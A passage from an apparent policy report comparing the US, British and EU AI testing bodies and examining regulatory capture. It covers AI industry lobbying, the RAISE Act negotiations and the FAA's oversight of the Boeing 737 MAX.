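The institute's dependence on goodwill became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with British testers until the US government had examined them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites Politico's account that the request came from Cairncross's office. An official said the request was meant to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and was also made "because they're American companies."

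Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the matter in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By then, British testers had gone 17 days without their usual early access.

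The American reason was serious. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people use the model. But the request let a centre with $10 million and no permanent director go first, and made the British team, with eight times the money, wait. A dangerous flaw that only the British team was equipped to find would have stayed hidden for longer, including from Americans.

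A foreign government asked two companies for a favour, and the institute, the best-funded testing body in the world, had no legal means of responding. No developer had captured the institute, and no British politician had pressured it.

### Should the British institute become a regulator?

By the time access returned, people in Westminster were already arguing about the institute's future. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The same month, the government announced plans to change the law and introduce a new way of responding to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

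In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises the institute's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Because cooperation is voluntary, developers may decline to share a model before release, disclose an incident, or act when they disagree with the institute about a danger. Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee wants the government to fill all of these gaps.

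Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to rely less on early access and do more work that does not require a developer's permission. It could help British companies that test and audit AI systems become trusted suppliers, and support Inspect until it becomes the industry's standard tool. It could also lead research on ways to verify what developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents. They think the institute's independence from both AI superpowers would make it an honest broker.

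This plan would make it harder for the US government to stop the institute's work, but it would also create a conflict of interest that the institute has so far mostly avoided. The institute would be expected to help British testing companies win contracts, in an industry the government hopes will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and that would give it a reason to praise their work. The research on verification carries less risk of such a conflict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff, who would have to do all this while still testing models.

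The committee's plan to give the institute enforcement powers could make developers less open with its researchers. Engineers who now discuss a model's weaknesses informally might bring a lawyer. Britain could avoid this by giving the powers to a separate regulator that takes advice from the institute, but then two offices would be looking for the same kind of staff. This arrangement would fit the committee's view that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government answerable to Parliament.

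A legal right of access would have been of limited help in September, because it would work poorly against a determined foreign government, though well against a reluctant company. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledges. Britain could refuse to let a company sell a model that British testers hadn't seen, but if Washington forbade the company to share it, the company might release the model in Britain later or not at all.

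### The European Union's AI Office

The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act makes the European Commission the supervisor of general-purpose AI models, a job the Commission does mostly through its AI Office, founded in 2024. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, using the developer's normal interface or other technical means, including access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the danger, and it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50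 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

The Act also deals better with the weakness of compute thresholds. A developer must notify the Commission when the computation used to train a model reaches 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable. It can amend the threshold without new legislation. Officials can therefore cover a dangerous model below the threshold, provided they can recognize it.

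The office may not have enough staff to use these powers. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but they also promote European AI, fund research and robotics, and coordinate policy. Only one of the office's units works on AI safety. Members of the European Parliament have complained since 2024 that the office is understaffed. Recruitment is harder than in London because the Commission normally hires only EU citizens and has rigid pay scales. Even on Kumar and Manning's lowest estimate of the number of models in 2028, each person in a 50-person safety unit would have to oversee about two.

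The office has tried to buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. That is close to CAISI's annual budget, although the contracts run for several years.

The EU's AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of up to 60 members, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. They advise the office on how to evaluate models and can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission can then open an evaluation. This is an unusual protection against both capture and neglect, because people who don't work for the Commission can formally warn it of a danger. They can't make it act, though, and part-time academics who haven't seen how a developer works from the inside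 may notice the danger late.

The office has mostly produced guidance so far. Its main achievement is a code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to send the office a report on each model and to report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

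The Hugging Face hack was reportable in Europe, but it became public about two weeks before the Commission could fine anyone for failing to report. Four months is also a short time in EU enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. A regulator working at that speed may punish a company fairly, but only after the model in question is long out of date.

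The AI Office is not independent of politics, because it is part of the Commission, whose members also want a strong European AI industry and good relations with Washington. The US mission to the EU objected to the code of practice while the experts were still writing it, and in July 2025 dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. An official deciding whether to withdraw an American model would have to consider tariffs as well as test results. The company could at least challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would expect the Commission to give its reasons.

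### Skill, power and independence

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | More than 125 staff in 2025, many on other work |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
| Power to stop a model | None, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
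| Published findings | Halted by August 2026 | Regular | Mostly guidance and codes |
| Political master | Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Science ministers and the Prime Minister | European Commission |

None of the three testing bodies combines skill, legal power and independence. Britain's has the most skill but no legal power, while the EU's has the most legal power and is still building its skill. In the United States, politicians can stop a model without consulting the testers, who have no statutory basis and little money.

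All three bodies belong to the executive branch, so they have little independence. None of their directors has a fixed term like those in Oldham's proposed commission. Their protections are indirect. British testers have a record of public findings that a minister would find awkward to contradict. The European panel can raise an alarm without asking officials, and the courts can overturn a decision. The American body, CAISI, had the same protection as the British testers until it stopped publishing.

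Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Congress could multiply CAISI's budget by eight for $70 million a year, a small sum in the federal budget, and could require it to publish. Parliament could pass a law on access to models in a single session. Europe has to find and hire dozens of specialists, which takes longer than changing a law. Letting British testers examine models on the Commission's behalf would be quicker, if both sides could agree on terms. The Commission would then depend on another government's staff for evidence in its own cases, and Britain would depend on the Commission for its right to see the models. The White House might object to both forms of dependence, since it was unwilling in September to let the same British testers see a new model first.

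## How does an industry capture its regulator, and has this happened in AI?

An industry can capture its regulator by rewarding politicians, controlling what officials know, or winning officials' trust and admiration. AI companies have spent heavily on lobbying and elections, and New York's RAISE Act lost some of its toughest provisions after they lobbied the governor. Nobody has proved that their lobbying caused the change, or that an AI regulator consistently serves the companies it oversees. Most of the offices that receive developer reports are too new to have much of a record.

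### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The classic account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, which an organized industry can supply.

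One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year, or $25 for each of about 200 million Americans. Anyone who took a day off work to study the quota and write to Congress would probably have lost more than that, so individuals had little reason to fight it. The industry gained about $2.5 billion a year, half of what the public lost. But if 100 companies had shared that gain equally, each would have had $25 million a year at stake, enough to pay for a large team of lobbyists.

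Consumers also find it harder to organize, because each can leave the work to others and still benefit. A small group of producers can more easily share the cost of a campaign, according to ProMarket's (2021) account of Stigler's reasoning.

Stigler also argued that existing oil companies preferred quotas to cash because new refiners would have claimed a share of any subsidy, while quotas limited competition. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

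The same arithmetic can work against regulation. Suppose a reporting rule would cost each of six AI developers $10 million a year and benefit each of 340 million Americans by 50 cents a year. The public would gain $170 million and the companies would lose $60 million. Each company could still sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly any citizen would spend an hour defending it.

Stigler's theory explains why an industry often has the advantage, but not how often it wins. When he tested the theory on 11 licensed occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. According to a later ProMarket essay, he "overclaims" in his most famous line. People now treat Stigler's article as almost synonymous with "regulatory capture," but it doesn't contain the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article.

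### Depending on the industry for information

The four lawyers who misread the hacking test are an example of what von Knebel calls information capture. Even an honest regulator has to depend on companies to some extent. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, says that financial regulators need frequent contact with firms to do their job, and that it is hard to judge objectively whether these relationships are essential or corrupting.

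American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so an industry can overwhelm a small staff with technical submissions. It can also shift the debate to subjects it knows better. If legislators are debating whether the public should accept a risk, a company might turn the discussion to the details of a benchmark. Those details may matter, but the people who could have contributed to the original debate will have little to say about them.

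### Identity, status and relationships

Officials can also adopt an industry's point of view even when they are well informed and expect no reward. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can happen.

The first is identity. People are more likely to trust members of their own group. In an experiment, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Kwak describes a visit that staff of America's new consumer finance bureau made to a large financial institution in 2010. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the institution's existing regulator.

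Status can have a similar effect. In another experiment, people offered more money to players whom the researchers labelled "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz. An official might likewise give too much weight to a famous AI researcher's opinion on a subject outside the researcher's own field, such as how to run an inspection.

The third is relationships. Officials hear the views of people they meet socially, and may find it unpleasant to disappoint them. An official and a company's safety director may have studied together, attend the same conferences and send their children to the same school, and both may believe they keep work and friendship apart.

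Kwak's theory is hard to test because officials can nearly always give a respectable reason for what they did. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that it is hard to find data on things like how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms. With so many versions of the idea, two researchers could study the same office and disagree about whether it was captured.

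### What would count as proof?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. For them, steady service to an industry at the public's expense is not enough, because the industry must also have brought it about through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, specifically enough that somebody could show the definition to be wrong.
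2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Showing that a company had a motive to capture its regulator doesn't prove that it did. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument gives the police a reason to investigate the son, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to convict him. Showing that a company benefited from a regulation doesn't prove capture either, because almost every regulation benefits somebody.

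They apply this to a famous 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while coming to share the railways' views. He was making a prediction, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture. Checking whether he was right requires looking at what the commission did.

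Carpenter and Moss distinguish two kinds of capture that people often confuse. In the first, which was Stigler's main concern, rules keep competitors out. In the second, which they call corrosive capture, the industry gets weaker rules or weaker enforcement. An AI regulator could fail in either way, by making it too expensive for new companies to compete or by accepting poor safety tests from existing ones.

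Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Evidence that companies have influenced an AI office is therefore not enough to justify closing it.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will cause them to miss some real cases, because a clever lobbyist leaves few records and an industry might influence a regulator's outlook without planning to. Their standard works well for historians and social scientists, but a legislature designing an office would be unwise to wait for that much proof before banning officials from owning shares in the companies they oversee.

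### What 17 experts said

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

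| Form of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers who advise officials | 10 |
| Information management, or choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewees gave examples of industry influence that would not show up in a count of lobbyists. Companies warned officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or promoted their own safety policies as a model for legislation. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. One expert recalled asking a group of researchers who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

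Most interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about companies obtaining weak regulation, or none, than about companies using strict regulation against competitors. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak describes in finance.

Interviews are a sensible way to study private meetings, which rarely leave public records. But these figures are counts of interviews, so they cannot show that agenda-setting is more common or more effective than lobbying. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have reminded interviewees of forms of influence they would not have raised themselves. Wei and colleagues set out to study harmful influence by companies, so the results provide little evidence about useful advice or pressure from other groups.

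The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but other interviewees wanted to promote innovation, competitiveness or the power of communities. This makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard hard to meet. A rule that delays a new model might look like a success to someone who cares most about preventing harm but a failure to someone who puts innovation first.

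### What 100 news articles contained

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They collected 25 of the articles through their own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

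They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common kinds involved efforts to shape public debate, followed by companies breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most frequent justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the paper's own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent. The paper's own collection deliberately consisted of articles about regulation and capture, so its high figures are unsurprising. The Reuters figures probably understate lobbying, because private meetings seldom become news stories.

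Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and chose none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. This is a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but the early disagreement suggests another team might produce quite different totals.

The list is also very broad, including "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and governments adopting an industry's way of framing an issue. A minister who says a law contains too much red tape may be repeating a lobbyist's line, or may have reached that view by reading the law. Readers usually can't tell which from an article. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list shows what to look for, but an example of something on it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence that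 policy had changed and that the company had caused the change.

### Lobbying and election spending

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. Industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

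The leading developers' lobbying budgets started small. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. By late 2025, the larger companies were also lobbying in the states. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills such as the RAISE Act.

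Companies and investors have put much more into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has more than $100 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The industry's campaign targeted Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Spending against one legislator can influence others who receive no industry money, because they can imagine being targeted too.

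Some of the industry's political money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, backed SB 1047 and then gave about $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump, who opposes state AI laws. Musk had many reasons for that donation, so not all of it should be counted as spending on AI policy.

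Even when the purpose of the spending is clear, the amount is a poor measure of success, because a company may spend most on the fights it expects to lose and may spend nothing on a politician who already agrees with it.

### Who has moved where

The moves of Chen, Cuéllar and Ball, who all contributed to *Trust but Verify*, are part of a wider pattern. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as Prime Minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic the same year.

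People have also moved from AI companies into government. Jade Leung joined the British institute from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded a non-profit research centre before he became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, before he joined the White House.

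The case that comes closest to showing an effect on policy involves Cédric O, France's former digital minister, who had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving office, he became a co-founding adviser and shareholder of Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act, according to two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

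Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the articles they analyzed, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Four involved officials who owned part of a company while in office. Owning part of a company is more worrying than having once worked there, because the official gains as soon as a decision raises the company's value.

None of these moves shows that anyone changed a decision to please an employer. To show capture, one would have to compare each person's decisions with those an equally qualified outsider would have made.

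### Was the RAISE Act a case of capture?

New York's RAISE Act offers a good test because its text can be compared before and after the industry's final lobbying campaign. Industry groups, including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, lobbied against the bill, but the legislature passed it in June 2025. The groups then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

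In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She and Bores then compromised. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the California text replaced the original, but that several provisions of the June bill survived.

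Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can infer the public interest from the laws that elected representatives have passed. That doesn't work well here, since the legislature and the governor were both elected and eventually agreed. The public interest could be defined more specifically as the state learning of a serious loss of control before anyone is hurt. Someone could show this definition to be wrong, for example by finding that early reports are so numerous and unreliable that they hide the important ones.

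By this definition, the final law is worse than the June bill. The bill covered some incidents that raised the risk of disaster without hurting anyone, while the final law mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. The San Francisco Public Press describes this as a change from an early warning system to "post-disaster documentation", made with 12 lines copied from California's law.

The June bill also banned companies from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Negotiations removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But they also produced the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules. If the office hires good staff, the state may understand more even though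 it receives fewer reports.

The industry wanted a weaker law and worked to get one. A group of technology companies and universities paid for advertisements against the bill. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) estimates that the advertisements cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that Hochul's proposal would have removed major provisions that the industry opposed.

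It is harder to show that this campaign caused the change. President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws, which gave New York a reason to choose a text that California had already adopted. Tech:NYC, an industry association, welcomed the final law because it would reduce the "patchwork" of state rules (Tech:NYC (2025)). Consistent rules benefit companies, but they may also benefit the public if the rules are good.

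Hochul also has a history of balancing unions against business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that her proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked. The association had told legislators that it preferred some of the June wording to California's. The American Prospect reported instead that Tech:NYC wanted the bill to resemble the California law and that Hochul changed it accordingly.

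Donations don't settle the matter. The American Prospect reports that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul, and that supporters of the bill did too. Some of its sources suspected that she delayed her decision to raise as much as possible from both sides. Transformer reports that Hochul's office denied that donations affect her decisions.

The consistency argument also has a weakness, because California's legislators had narrowed their own definition of an incident during the same lobbying campaign, in the weeks before they passed SB 53. If the companies helped shape that text, they could gain in New York simply because Hochul copied it.

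The evidence therefore partly meets Carpenter and Moss's second requirement. It also shows intent and action, but doesn't establish the cause. Drafts and messages between the governor's office and lobbyists might establish it. If they showed that Hochul's staff had chosen California's text before the companies asked for it, the case for capture would be much weaker. Even proof that the companies influenced this one law would not show that the new office, which had not yet opened, would consistently serve them.

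### Do incumbents want strict rules?

Many critics of AI regulation think the real danger is the opposite of corrosive capture. Compliance has fixed costs that weigh more on small companies, so even useful rules can drive out smaller competitors. If a safety report costs $5 million, that is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion, 1 percent for one with $500 million, and half for one with $10 million. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose work Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes, makes this point about fixed costs in drug approval and in the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

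*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially vulnerable to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and regulators know less than those companies. Lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may therefore make capture more likely.

State legislators have tried to avoid this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Politics doesn't always favour the largest companies. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

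Revenue thresholds don't solve the problem for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to shut down all copies of a dangerous model. A closed developer, which keeps its model on its own servers, could comply, but a company that publishes the weights could not, however large or careful it was. Such a rule might be right for a very dangerous model, but it would also remove some of the closed developers' competitors, and officials should expect closed developers to support it for both reasons.

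There is less evidence that incumbents are pursuing this strategy. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run already costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

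Companies may also say one thing in public and another in private. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license powerful models. The next month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. OpenAI doesn't seem to have wanted the strictest possible rules, although it could have wanted only a licensing system it could influence.

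Motives may have changed since then. Another person Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not succeeded commercially. The leading developers now have large businesses to protect. OpenAI's request for a stronger California law may reflect real concern after the Hugging Face hack, a wish to burden competitors, or both. The specific rules it requests are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A company that wants safety should accept rules that are expensive for itself, while one that wants protection from competitors will prefer rules it already meets.

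### Capture by other groups

Stigler's reasoning applies to any small group that cares strongly about a policy. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists can also capture a regulator, for instance if they value safety more than the public does. Kwak notes that critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of serving environmental groups. People who care strongly about protecting the environment are more likely to apply to work there, just as people who fear advanced AI are more likely to apply to an office that tests it.

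In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico later reported that Google and Microsoft had helped to fund other congressional fellows who worked on AI. Both programmes gave the government free expertise and gave outsiders some say over who supplied it. The distinction between advocates and industry isn't always clear, because Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

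An office influenced by safety advocates might hire only people who share the advocates' forecasts and keep demanding more tests of a harmless model. Critics who allege this kind of capture should have to meet the same standard of proof as those who allege capture by industry. Advocacy groups helped write SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it, and the laws that followed were weaker. No American state office has yet had the power to block a model on these groups' behalf.

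Other groups could become more important as AI affects more jobs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, healthcare, lawyers, financial firms and the media among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to influence a central regulator. A medical association could honestly warn that a model gives dangerous advice while hoping to protect its members' incomes. Such groups would have little to gain from an office that deals only with catastrophic risks, but many more of them would be drawn to one with a remit as broad as Oldham's proposed commission, which covered job losses.

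### Influence and advice

Much of what companies tell regulators is useful. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially where officials need technical knowledge. They count influence as capture only when it leads to a policy that unjustifiably puts private interests before public ones.

Suppose a regulator proposes that developers publish every question in their tests for dangerous abilities. A developer objects that future models might learn the answers in training, which would make the tests useless. Not publishing the questions would also save the developer work and help it keep secrets, but the objection is correct. If the regulator confirms the problem with an independent tester and lets developers submit the questions privately, it has taken good advice from an interested party.

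Now suppose the same developer says that the scores should be secret too, and the office agrees without asking anyone else. The developer might be right again, if publishing a score would tell an attacker which model to steal. But this time the office doesn't know whether the advice is good, and the public has lost a way to check the office's work. One such decision may be an ordinary mistake, but if the mistakes keep happening and keep favouring the companies that gave the advice, investigators would have good reason to look for capture.

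## What do regulators in other industries show about capture and its remedies?

Inquiries into two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that the regulators had too few experts and tended to favour the industries they oversaw. Boeing's regulator failed mainly because its staff did not understand a piece of software. At the drilling regulator, the lack of expertise is harder to separate from the bias towards industry, because the government's interest in oil revenue helped keep the agency weak. The usual remedies have had mixed results. The prospect of a job in industry seems to have made some officials tougher and others more lenient. A law that made drug companies pay for reviews sped up approvals but may have led to the approval of some unsafe drugs.

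### Boeing employees working for the regulator

An aircraft maker may not sell a new model in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has limited staff, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in industry do part of the checking. Some of Boeing's own employees approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that most aviation authorities delegate certification work. Experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, the FAA and NASA wrote the report, which says extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself, provided the authority stays closely involved. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new and critical ones.

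The FAA eventually delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 percent. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

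About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. Some of these technical staff were new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

### What the FAA did not understand

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the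 aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer further, but did not update the certification plans it had given the FAA. Some of the agency's staff learned of the change anyway.

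| FAA office | Its job on the 737 MAX | Knew of the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle certification office | Flying the aircraft to test its handling | Yes |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervising Boeing's delegated employees | No |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding what training pilots needed | No |

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, which made MCAS more powerful, the company asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The group agreed, still thinking of the earlier, weaker version. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

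Boeing had a reason to keep attention away from the MCAS software, because one of its main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the agency about MCAS by name and called it new. That can also be true, since the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had heard of MCAS, but in fragments that went to disconnected groups.

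Boeing had revised documents for the older 737 and scattered its description of MCAS among several of them, which made the fragments hard to put together. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis without the detailed assumptions, and too late to influence the design. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA also relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Boeing did not list MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA did not focus on it.

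One of the hidden assumptions was about how quickly pilots respond. Boeing followed guidance under which a pilot notices a malfunction within one second and responds three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily correct. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". In ten seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer 2.7 degrees. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test. The House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

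The FAA could have questioned the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds without seeing Boeing's data. The international reviewers found no studies to support the figure, part of which dated from the 1960s, but did find research showing that airline pilots often take much longer. But the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, and nobody had told them that MCAS needed their attention.

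The FAA first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Its staff concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how the system worked. Managers were still reviewing the staff's report when a second aircraft crashed.

### How much of this was capture?

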